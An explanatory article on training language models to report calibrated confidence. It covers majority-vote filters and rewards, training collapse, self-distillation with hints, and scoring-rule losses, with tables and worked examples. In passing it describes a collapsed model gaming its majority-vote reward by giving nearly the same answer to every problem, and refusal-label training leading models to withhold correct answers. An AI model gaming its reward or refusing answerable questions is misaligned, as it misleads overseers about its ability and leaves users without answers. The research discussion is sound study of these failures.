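Hager and colleagues conclude that their method causes no notable drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's 8-point loss on MMLU. They didn't train these models with wrong answers left out, so the cause of the loss is unclear. The method may still be worth the lost accuracy for someone who can ignore doubtful answers. On SocialIQA, 83.3% of the answers that the trained Llama marked "high" or "very high" confidence were correct.

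A developer can also keep wrong answers without teaching the model to repeat them, by training only on the confidence figure in those examples. Using this approach and an even spread of targets, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* raised Qwen3-8B's average AUROC on maths from 0.719 to 0.799, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%. On general reasoning and trivia, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose by a point but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

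Training can also lower a model's accuracy on other subjects while its accuracy on the training subject holds steady. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA alone, its accuracy on new trivia questions went from 49% to 50%, but its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 21% to 6%.

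## Why can the same filter help when a model is trained to answer?

When the target is only an answer, a model learns little of use from an item whose majority answer is wrong. Training on "Sydney" without a low confidence figure attached reinforces the mistake. Dropping these items matters most when a model trains on its own majority votes for many rounds, because errors in one round help produce the labels for the next. In experiments from May 2026, models that trained on all their majority answers improved and then collapsed, while models that trained only on the correct ones stayed stable.

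Even when the filter helps, it moves training towards questions the model can already answer, and some of the ways to bring hard questions back cause other problems.

### Using the majority vote as a reward

Developers often have plenty of questions but no gold answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority vote instead. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each round has four steps:

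1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The modal answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses 32 of the samples to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three maths benchmarks and GPQA Diamond rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Each round takes a new majority vote from the updated model, so the labels can improve as the model does. Zuo and colleagues found that a trained model could become more accurate than its original majority vote.

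If the modal answer is right, the vote gives every sample exactly the reward that a gold answer would have given. If it is wrong, the vote can reverse the lesson. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turns each reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards,

and pushes the model towards samples with positive advantages and away from samples with negative ones. Here are the advantages for the invented tungsten question.

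| Answer | Samples | Advantage with the gold answer | Advantage with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | 5 | −0.65 | +1 |
| Tungsten (right) | 3 | +1.53 | −1 |
| Rhenium | 2 | −0.65 | −1 |

When the most common answer to a question is wrong, training on it pushes the model away from the right answer. The modal-answer filter drops the question, so it doesn't push the model either way. This is better than training on the most common answer but worse than training on the gold answer.

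On the Canberra question, the filter does no worse than the gold answer, because the model learns nothing with either. None of the ten samples is right, so scoring them against the gold answer gives each a reward of 0, and no sample is above or below the mean. Scoring them by the vote would have rewarded "Sydney".

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated voting leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best the model can do in one round is to move to a new probability p′ with

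p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p ÷ (1 − p).

The odds of the majority answer grow by a constant factor each round, and the formula is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose the factor is 2. In three rounds, tantalum would go from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%, and tungsten would fall from 30% to about 7%. Real updates change the probabilities by less than this. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and gains probability in every round, the model ends up giving it every time.

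At that point, the error is very hard to undo. When all the samples agree, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Even switching to gold answers wouldn't help, because there would be no right sample to reward.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) observed right answers disappearing in this way in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked the 3B model Llama 3.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the problems where the model got worse or ended up always wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never by the last third. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes checking answers with outside tools before counting the votes.

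The damage can spread to the whole model. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO, the large set of maths problems that Shafayat and colleagues also used. Rewards based on voting at first worked as well as rewards based on gold answers, but accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Changing the training settings mostly changed how soon accuracy fell. With the most stable settings, training lasted about 1,000 steps before the fall.

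Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a 7B model, whose performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. It eventually wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. A model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote. They suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with gold answers to find the peak.

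However, wrong-majority items don't always do harm. He et al. also trained a model on one problem at a time, rewarding certainty instead of using a vote. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Yet strengthening a wrong answer to one problem sometimes improved accuracy on others. Training on small sets was also fairly safe. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. This may partly explain why TTRL did so well on the AIME, which has only 30 problems.

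### Masking the wrong majorities

The closest test of the modal-answer filter in this setting comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 models on DAPO with eight samples per problem and compared three kinds of label:

- gold answers
- majority answers
- majority answers, with a weight of zero on every problem whose majority answer was wrong

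The last of these is a modal-answer filter. The models trained on every majority answer improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Their pseudo-labels became less accurate before the sharp decline, as expected from the feedback loop. Performance stayed stable when the wrong majorities were masked. The same pattern appeared in Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family, and in logic puzzles about who is lying.

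Wang, Lu and colleagues show the masked runs only as training curves. They give scores for the other two kinds of label, which are averaged here over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority answers | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6% | 26.3% | 30.1% |

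The majority scores probably come from before the collapse, since the stated goal was to get the best model from any point in training, but they are still 3.5 to 9.1 points below the gold scores. The gap was much wider on the logic puzzles, where Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.8% and reached only 3.6% with majority answers, against 20.9% with gold. When a model gets almost everything wrong, very few of its majority answers are correct, so it has little to learn from.

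A second experiment in the same paper multiplied the advantages from the gold answer by exp(−100s), where s is the distance between the gold advantages and the majority ones. A question therefore keeps its full weight if the majority is right (s = 0) and practically none if it is wrong. This is another form of the modal-answer filter, and in most models it performed about as well as training on all the gold answers. On Phi-4-mini, both this method and ordinary gold training tended to collapse without a penalty for drifting from the original model, so wrong majorities are evidently not the only cause of collapse.

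These experiments are more useful for explaining the collapse than for choosing a training method. Masking requires a gold answer for every question, and a developer who has those can reward right answers directly, which would also work for the tungsten question. Methods that need few or no gold answers have to estimate which votes to trust, or buy labels for a few selected questions.

The filter also discards less in reinforcement learning than it did in Cacioli's experiment. When a question passes the filter, training still pushes the model away from the samples that lost the vote, whereas Cacioli's filtered data contained only right answers. The vote also happens again each time a question comes up, so a question that was filtered out can return once the model improves.

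### More samples cannot fix a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when a developer without gold answers can get better labels by taking more samples. Its analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let p be the chance that one sample is right and m the number of samples, which is odd to avoid ties.

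If p is below one half, the underlying majority is wrong: an unlimited number of samples would settle on the wrong answer. Let B be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The other source of error is sampling variation, V, which is the chance that the m samples produce a different majority from the underlying one. The chance that the label is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

This equals V when the underlying majority is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. Sampling variation shrinks quickly as m grows, because

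V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value.

For example, if the model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, both rates are 0.1 from one half, so the bound is exp(−0.02m) for each. The exact chances come from the binomial distribution.

| Samples | Bound on V | Exact V | Chance of a wrong label, p = 60% | Chance of a wrong label, p = 40% |
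|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 27% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 201 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Taking more samples nearly eliminates wrong labels on the first question but makes a wrong label more likely on the second. If 70% of a training set resembled the first question and 30% the second, the share of wrong labels would fall from 39% with 15 samples to 32% with 65, then level off at 30%.

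Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with less than half of the samples, as it did with 40% on the Suez Canal question. The important quantity is then the leading answer's margin over the runner-up.

In practice, too, drawing more samples made training steadier but did not make the labels correct. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5B maths model on 83 problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, going from 16 to 64 samples made the labels and the results steadier. But when they trained a weaker 1.5B model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, nearly all its majority answers were wrong, and accuracy ended at zero even as agreement rose towards 100%. Using a small training set evidently does not prevent this failure when the model starts out wrong on almost every problem.

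Identifying a wrong underlying majority generally requires outside information, such as the gold answers the modal-answer filter uses. With few samples, though, the filter also drops good questions by chance. At 15 samples, it would drop the 60% question about one time in five.

### The drift towards easy questions

Any filter that checks correctness removes more hard questions than easy ones. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) documented this in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set built by sampling solutions to existing problems and discarding the wrong ones. This answer-level filter left no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original data but received only 10.5% of the new solutions. A modal-answer filter on the same samples would have dropped at least as many of these problems.

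Tong and colleagues responded by sampling more solutions to hard problems. One version of their method collected 40 correct solutions per problem where possible. Another collected more for harder problems, up to 192 each. With about 590,000 training examples in either case, the second version raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 46.6%, from 39.7% with ordinary filtering. Stronger models gained less, and Llama 3 70B's average over six benchmarks rose by only 0.8 points. Adding one solution for each missed problem hardly helped on MATH.

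The sampling took around 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. This wasn't strictly self-training, because a separate 7B maths model wrote all the solutions.

This remedy suits the answer-level filter, which keeps a hard question as soon as one sample is right, but it would do little for the modal-answer filter. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often, thousands of extra samples will yield many right solutions, but the modal answer will still be wrong and the filter will still drop the question.

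Repeating the process can make the drift worse. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) put four models through several rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. They call the gradual loss of solutions to hard questions "tail narrowing". Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the models ended up worse than if they had trained once on the original human-written solutions.

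In more recent work on voting rewards, Lin and colleagues also found that training mostly helps with questions a model can already solve. They compared three models' accuracy on each problem before and after training, and classed 44.5% of problems as already solvable, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. These runs didn't use a correctness filter, so the results don't measure what one would do.

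On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems were labeled "degraded" for the 3B Llama model, yet its reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If its accuracy on all of those problems had ended at zero, its overall accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Many of the losses must have been partial, unless the reported score comes from an earlier point in training.

In the same study, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples on MATH-500 were right while its votes were still changing from step to step, but only 3.3% were right once the votes had settled. This suggests that the early period is the best time to learn from right answers that are losing the vote. The modal-answer filter discards those answers along with the wrong majority.

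### Hints can bring hard questions back, at a cost

Ding and colleagues tried to recover hard questions by giving the model help and sampling again. The help could be the gold answer, a worked solution, feedback from a stronger model or the first few steps of a solution. Hints took far fewer samples than repeated sampling without them. For Llama 3 8B, giving the first few steps took 320,000 samples and produced an average accuracy of 41.6% on three benchmarks. Sampling hard questions up to 128 times without hints took 1.26 million samples and produced 37.6%.

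Finding correct solutions to more questions didn't guarantee a better model. When Llama 3 8B was shown the gold answer, it found at least one correct solution for 98.5% of questions, but the trained model scored only 38.7%. Showing it the first steps instead covered fewer questions, 90.2%, but produced a better model. Ding and colleagues also found that a model shown a full worked solution tended to skip steps in its own.

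Work by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggests that hints can do deeper damage. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, they studied self-distillation, in which a model that can see the solution teaches a copy that can't. They chose 100 maths problems that a 7B reasoning model (a version of DeepSeek-R1) solved one to four times in eight attempts, then counted ten words that tend to signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

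| What the model saw | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and the full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model saw the full solution, its responses got shorter, and doubt words fell from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to 5.

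Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 responses written without help, and separately on 800 written with the full solution in view. All the responses were correct, so both sets would pass any correctness filter.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on responses written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
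| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

The harm seems to come from copying reasoning that depends on information the model won't have later. Training on right answers alone isn't the cause, because the unaided set did little harm. A model that already has the solution doesn't need to check its steps, so a model trained to imitate it stops catching its own mistakes.

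*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same group, found a similar effect in five models. Each was fine-tuned on 800 of its own correct responses, with expressions of doubt suppressed. A 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Some of the smaller drops are weak evidence, since a fall from 16.7% to 10.0% on a 30-problem test is only two problems.

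The responses with less doubt were also much shorter, so the effects of doubt and length are hard to separate. To test doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during reinforcement learning, even in right answers. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Responses also got shorter, so the test supports a role for doubt but doesn't rule out one for length.

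Suppressing doubt can be harmless, or even efficient, on narrow tasks. Self-distillation has worked well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. In the maths experiments, it quickly reached high training scores on sets of up to 128 problems, with responses as little as one-eighth as long. But the models did worse on unfamiliar problems, and the drop was larger with smaller training sets.

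Hints that reveal less may be safer. When the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning, self-distillation did less damage, although the 7B model still ended up below its starting accuracy. The modal-answer filter might also reduce doubt slightly without any hints, because easy questions call for less second-guessing, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Does self-improvement make models overconfident?

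The evidence on calibration is thinner, and little of it concerns filtering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two models became increasingly overconfident over rounds of self-improvement on MMLU. In most of their tests, however, "self-improvement" meant prompting a model to criticise and revise its answers, without any training. They also measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it.

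After fine-tuning, a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate and worse calibrated, while the older Llama 2 7B improved on both measures compared with basic prompting. The training data came from earlier work on self-correction, so neither result shows what happens when a model trains on its own filtered answers.

Training on majority votes gives a clearer reason to expect overconfidence, because it rewards agreement directly. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' failed AIME run, agreement approached 100% while nearly every majority answer was wrong. If agreement reached 100% on every question, it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Masking wrong majorities removes the direct reward for agreeing on an error. But training still increases agreement on the remaining questions, and that increase could carry over to questions the model gets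 wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their masked models but not their calibration.

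## What can replace the filter when a model is trained to report confidence?

The simplest replacement is to keep every item but train the model only on the confidence figure. The model then learns to give its wrong answers low confidence without learning to repeat them. Other methods reward accurate confidence during reinforcement learning, relabel doubtful answers as "I am unsure", use the spread of sampled answers as the target, or repair a model's confidence after training it for accuracy. (Adding a few wrong answers per question and training on every modal answer, which Hager and Steyvers and their colleagues tried, also avoid the filter.)

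Most of these methods improved AUROC, calibration or both. But the studies mainly compared them with the original model or with another kind of training, so Cacioli's unfiltered run is the only known direct comparison with the modal-answer filter.

### Training only on the confidence figure

Fine-tuning adds up a loss over the tokens in each training example, and a developer can leave some tokens out of the sum. For the invented Canberra question, the example might read "Sydney, 0%", with only the "0%" counting towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to answer "Sydney".

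Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, did this with the maths questions in GSM8K. They sampled ten solutions per question, marked them against the gold answer and used the fraction that were correct as the confidence target. Questions whose most common answer was wrong stayed in the data with low targets. The table gives results before and after training, including on MATH-500, which is harder and was not in the training data.

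| Model | Questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.506 → 0.813 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 68.7% → 71.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 0.496 → 0.630 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 41.2% → 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.496 → 0.677 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 67.9% → 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 0.599 → 0.603 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 55.0% → 56.4% |

Accuracy changed even though the loss excluded the answers, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence figures. Jang and colleagues attribute the change to new self-checking behavior. After training, about 20% of Llama's responses on GSM8K included a self-check, up from under 1.5%, and its responses were longest when its confidence was low.

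A 15-point gain on MATH-500 is still surprising for a model that never trained on an answer, but formatting may explain part of it. In one of the paper's examples, the original model fills the answer field with a whole sentence, while the trained model writes only "$120". A strict grading script could accept only the second.

The control run also calls for some caution, because random confidence labels gave Llama about two-thirds of the improvement in calibration error on GSM8K. Its error was about 0.05 higher than with real labels, which puts it near 0.11. A model can get this far by learning a more typical confidence level, without learning which answers are more likely to be correct. AUROC would show whether it had learned that, but the paper doesn't report AUROC for the control.

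The confidence figure should come after the answer. When Jang and colleagues asked for it before the reasoning, accuracy fell below the original model's. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* also trains only on the figure, but places it partway through the reasoning, after a fixed phrase about confidence in "the answer so far".

A developer who also wants to teach the model to answer can use a mixed version. CalibSFT, the method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trains the confidence figure on every response but the reasoning and answer only on correct ones. It averages the loss over each part separately, so that a long chain of reasoning doesn't drown out a confidence figure of a few tokens. The target for each response is

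c* = λq + (1 − λ)z,

where q is the question's sample accuracy, z is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.5 by default. The tungsten question has a sample accuracy of 30%, so its three right responses get a target of 65% and its seven wrong ones get 15%. The average is still 30%, but the model also has a reason to tell its right responses from its wrong ones.

### A loss that knows 90% is close to 95%

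Ordinary cross-entropy treats confidence figures as unrelated labels. If the target is 95%, it gives no credit for putting probability on "90%" instead of "5%". *ConfTuner* replaces it with a tokenized Brier score. If the model gives figure i out of N a probability of qᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

ℓ = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

Suppose the model answers "Sydney", then reports a confidence of "95%" with probability 0.6 and "5%" with probability 0.4. The answer is wrong, so the loss is 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.5425. Moving 0.1 of the probability from "95%" to "5%" lowers the loss to 0.4525.

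This loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best figure to state is the true chance of being right. If that chance is η, stating p costs on average

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the expected loss is lowest at p = η. When η is 30%, the expected loss is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.273 for stating 5% and 0.633 for stating 95%.

The tokenized Brier score is also lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its actual accuracy, which is useful with greedy decoding. Suppose a model gets 30% of a group of questions right but can't tell which ones. If the targets are 95% for right answers and 5% for wrong ones, cross-entropy trains the model to give "95%" a probability of 0.3 and "5%" a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding prints "5%". The tokenized Brier score trains it to print "30%". This loss might therefore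 have led Cacioli's model to use the middle of the scale, although *ConfTuner*'s experiments didn't use Cacioli's data.

However, a proper scoring rule can't correct for filtered data. If every answer in the training set is right, the model scores best by reporting 100% confidence on every question.

*ConfTuner* needs gold answers to grade the model's responses, but it needs only one response per question. It trained three models on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions from HotpotQA. The results below are averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

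| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 → 0.674 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.616 → 0.686 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 → 0.681 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

Qwen's calibration error on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42 after training. The proof identifies the best possible output, but it doesn't guarantee that a short training run will reach it. Accuracy usually fell a little, and the largest loss was 5.7 percentage points.

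One way to avoid that loss is to have a separate model rate the answers without changing them. The trained Llama's ratings of GPT-4o's answers had an average AUROC of 0.628, slightly better than the 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures the model's confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens, instead of having the model write out a number. It trains this confidence directly by regression, while training the answers with reinforcement learning.

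### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

Reinforcement learning can teach confidence without a prepared target for each question. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state its confidence c, then gave it the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part subtracted is the Brier score.

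It might seem that a model could do well by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The correctness term prevents this. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p², so a model with accurate confidence always gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer more likely to be right. Two similar rewards don't have this property, as the table shows for a model that always states the true chance.

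| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Brier alone | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone and confidence is reported accurately, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a better expected score than one that is 80% likely to be right. Adding a reward for correctness fixes this, but if the log score then replaces the Brier score, the wrong answer still scores better than one that is 50% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with any suitably bounded proper scoring rule, which excludes the log score because it is unbounded.

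They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Two-thirds of these lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A modal-answer filter would probably have removed a large share of the questions with missing paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
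|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one point. On maths, it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the model's AUROC was 0.67, well below the 0.78 of a separate classifier trained to spot wrong answers. A short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning also brought the model's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

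Later papers change the confidence reward in several ways:

- *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares every response to a question with the same estimated success rate. This teaches how hard the question is but not which responses are right.
- *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) mixes the group's success rate with the response's own correctness, much as CalibSFT does, and calculates separate advantages for answers and confidence. It penalises the absolute distance from the target, which favours the median target over the mean. With equal weights, a model that couldn't tell its right tungsten responses from its wrong ones would do best to state 15%, not 30%.
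- *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

A scoring-rule reward can teach the model something even on the Canberra question, where a reward for correctness alone teaches it nothing. The Brier term gives wrong samples a higher reward when they state lower confidence. This works only if the samples state different confidence figures, which is rare when a model's confidence output is stuck.

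CalibSFT is meant to solve that problem by widening the range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested it with five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B. Starting from CalibSFT raised average AUROC from 0.781 to 0.847 on maths and from 0.673 to 0.704 on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly. The CalibSFT runs had an extra stage of training, but the gain appeared with every method.

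For three of the five methods, training still filtered the data by skipping every question whose eight samples were all right or all wrong. This common shortcut makes sense when the reward depends only on correctness, but with a confidence reward it discards consistent errors like "Sydney". It does less damage than the modal-answer filter because it removes both extremes and keeps wrong answers to the remaining questions, but a developer training a model to report confidence should probably turn it off.

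### Labelling doubtful answers "I am unsure"

A developer could also keep items whose majority answer is wrong and change their target to "I am unsure". *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues) cites R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) as an example of training models to abstain when uncertain.

In Cacioli's data, this would put the new label on 893 of the 2,000 items, so label entropy would not collapse. But the label is crude, because the tungsten question, which had three right samples, would get the same label as the Canberra question, which had none.

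It also matters whether the label follows the answer or replaces it. "Tungsten, but I am unsure" still gives the user an answer to check. If Cacioli's unfiltered model had replaced every answer it marked 5% with "I am unsure", it would have withheld 22% of its correct answers.

The mix of training items can make a model refuse too often. Suppose a model has learned the proportions in its training data and uses greedy decoding. If the data includes every item, the model refuses when its modal answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the developer drops half of the items with right modal answers, the odds of a modal answer being right in the data halve, and the model refuses when the true chance is below 67%. Developers who use refusal labels should therefore measure how many right answers the model withholds as well as how many errors it avoids.

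Models can also abstain too rarely. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable questions, as evidence that models struggle to abstain appropriately and that training them to reason often makes this worse.

### Using the spread of answers as the target

Reducing a distribution of sampled answers to one confidence figure discards information. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model to predict the distribution of meanings among the main model's sampled answers. It makes this prediction before the main model starts to answer. A widely spread distribution suggests that the question is hard, and the probability the distribution assigns to a particular answer suggests how reliable that answer is.

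On TriviaQA and MMLU, the small model was competitive with repeated sampling at predicting hallucinations, without needing new samples each time. The sampled distributions require no gold answers, so there is no reason to drop items whose majority answer is wrong. But as with agreement, the main weakness is that a wrong answer can get high confidence. For the Canberra question, the small model would learn to predict "Sydney" with 90% probability.

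Li and colleagues combine the spread of wrong answers with gold answers in a method called CogAlign. Let s be sample accuracy, u the share of samples that decline to answer, and D the entropy of the wrong answers, scaled so that ten different answers in ten samples give 1. The confidence target is

0.25 × (1 − u) × (1 − D) if no sample is right, and

s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × D otherwise.

(In the second case, D also counts declining as a wrong answer.)

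| Question | Sample accuracy | CogAlign target |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | 100% | 100% |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 40% | 45% |
| Element with atomic number 74? | 30% | 35% |
| Capital of Australia? | 0% | 21% |
| A question with ten different wrong answers | 0% | 0% |

One half of the formula gives extra confidence to a right answer when the wrong answers are scattered. The other half gives a question more confidence when the model is consistently wrong, so "Sydney" gets 21% and random guesses get nothing. That is harder to defend if the aim is to predict correctness, but Li and colleagues want stated confidence to reflect what the model believes.

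Even so, the method did better than plain sample accuracy in the main test, which averaged results on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.642 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.702 to 0.727 for Mistral 7B. Calibration error fell from 10.2 to 7.5 percentage points for Llama and from 14.8 to 7.8 for Mistral. The method also usually did better on four other datasets.

Another test is biased in CogAlign's favor. On a scale of 0 to 10, the Llama trained with CogAlign reported an average confidence of 9.1 on questions it always got right and 5.4 on questions it always got wrong. With plain sample accuracy as the target, the gap was only 1.2 points. However, the always-wrong group included only questions with widely scattered wrong answers, to which CogAlign gives the lowest targets. It left out questions like the Canberra one.

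### Training for accuracy, then repairing confidence

The filter can also stay in place for answers if a later stage teaches confidence from unfiltered examples. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come close to this. They started with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on two kinds of example:

- **Answers:** For maths and trivia, they sampled from the model until it produced a right answer, and trained on that. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they used the gold labels.
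- **Judgements:** They showed the model a mix of its right and wrong answers to maths and trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and trained it to reply "Yes" or "No".

The model's confidence in a maths or trivia answer is then P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)), where Yes and No are its possible judgements of whether the answer is correct. Wrong answers appear in training only as answers to judge, so the model never trains on producing them. For classification, its confidence is the probability it assigns to the chosen label.

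| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tasks | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.806 | 0.163 | 78.2% |
| More reinforcement learning on the same data | 0.809 | 0.135 | 80.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 | 82.0% |

The extra fine-tuning made the model's confidence more accurate and made intermediate confidence values more common. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a trivia question fell below a cut-off. With the original model, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

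Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence and fine-tuning fixes it. Their comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, because the reward depended only on whether each "Yes" or "No" was correct. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model gets the most reward by saying "Yes" every time, which pushes P(Yes) towards 100%. The Brier reward in Damani and colleagues' work removes that incentive. All seven of Xie and colleagues' test tasks also appeared in the training data, so it isn't clear how well the fine-tuning fix carries over to new tasks.

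Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's original solutions instead lowered accuracy to 83.1%.

### Balancing the confidence targets

Keeping every item can still leave most targets at the two ends of the confidence scale, as in Cacioli's data. CalibSFT addresses this by selecting the same number of responses for each confidence value. Its developers sampled about 1.85 million responses from Qwen3-8B and kept 349 for each of 100 values, or 34,900 in all.

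*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that balancing widened the range of stated confidence figures but left calibration about the same. The version trained without balancing could already separate right answers from wrong ones, so the main benefit of balancing may be the variety it provides for later reinforcement learning.

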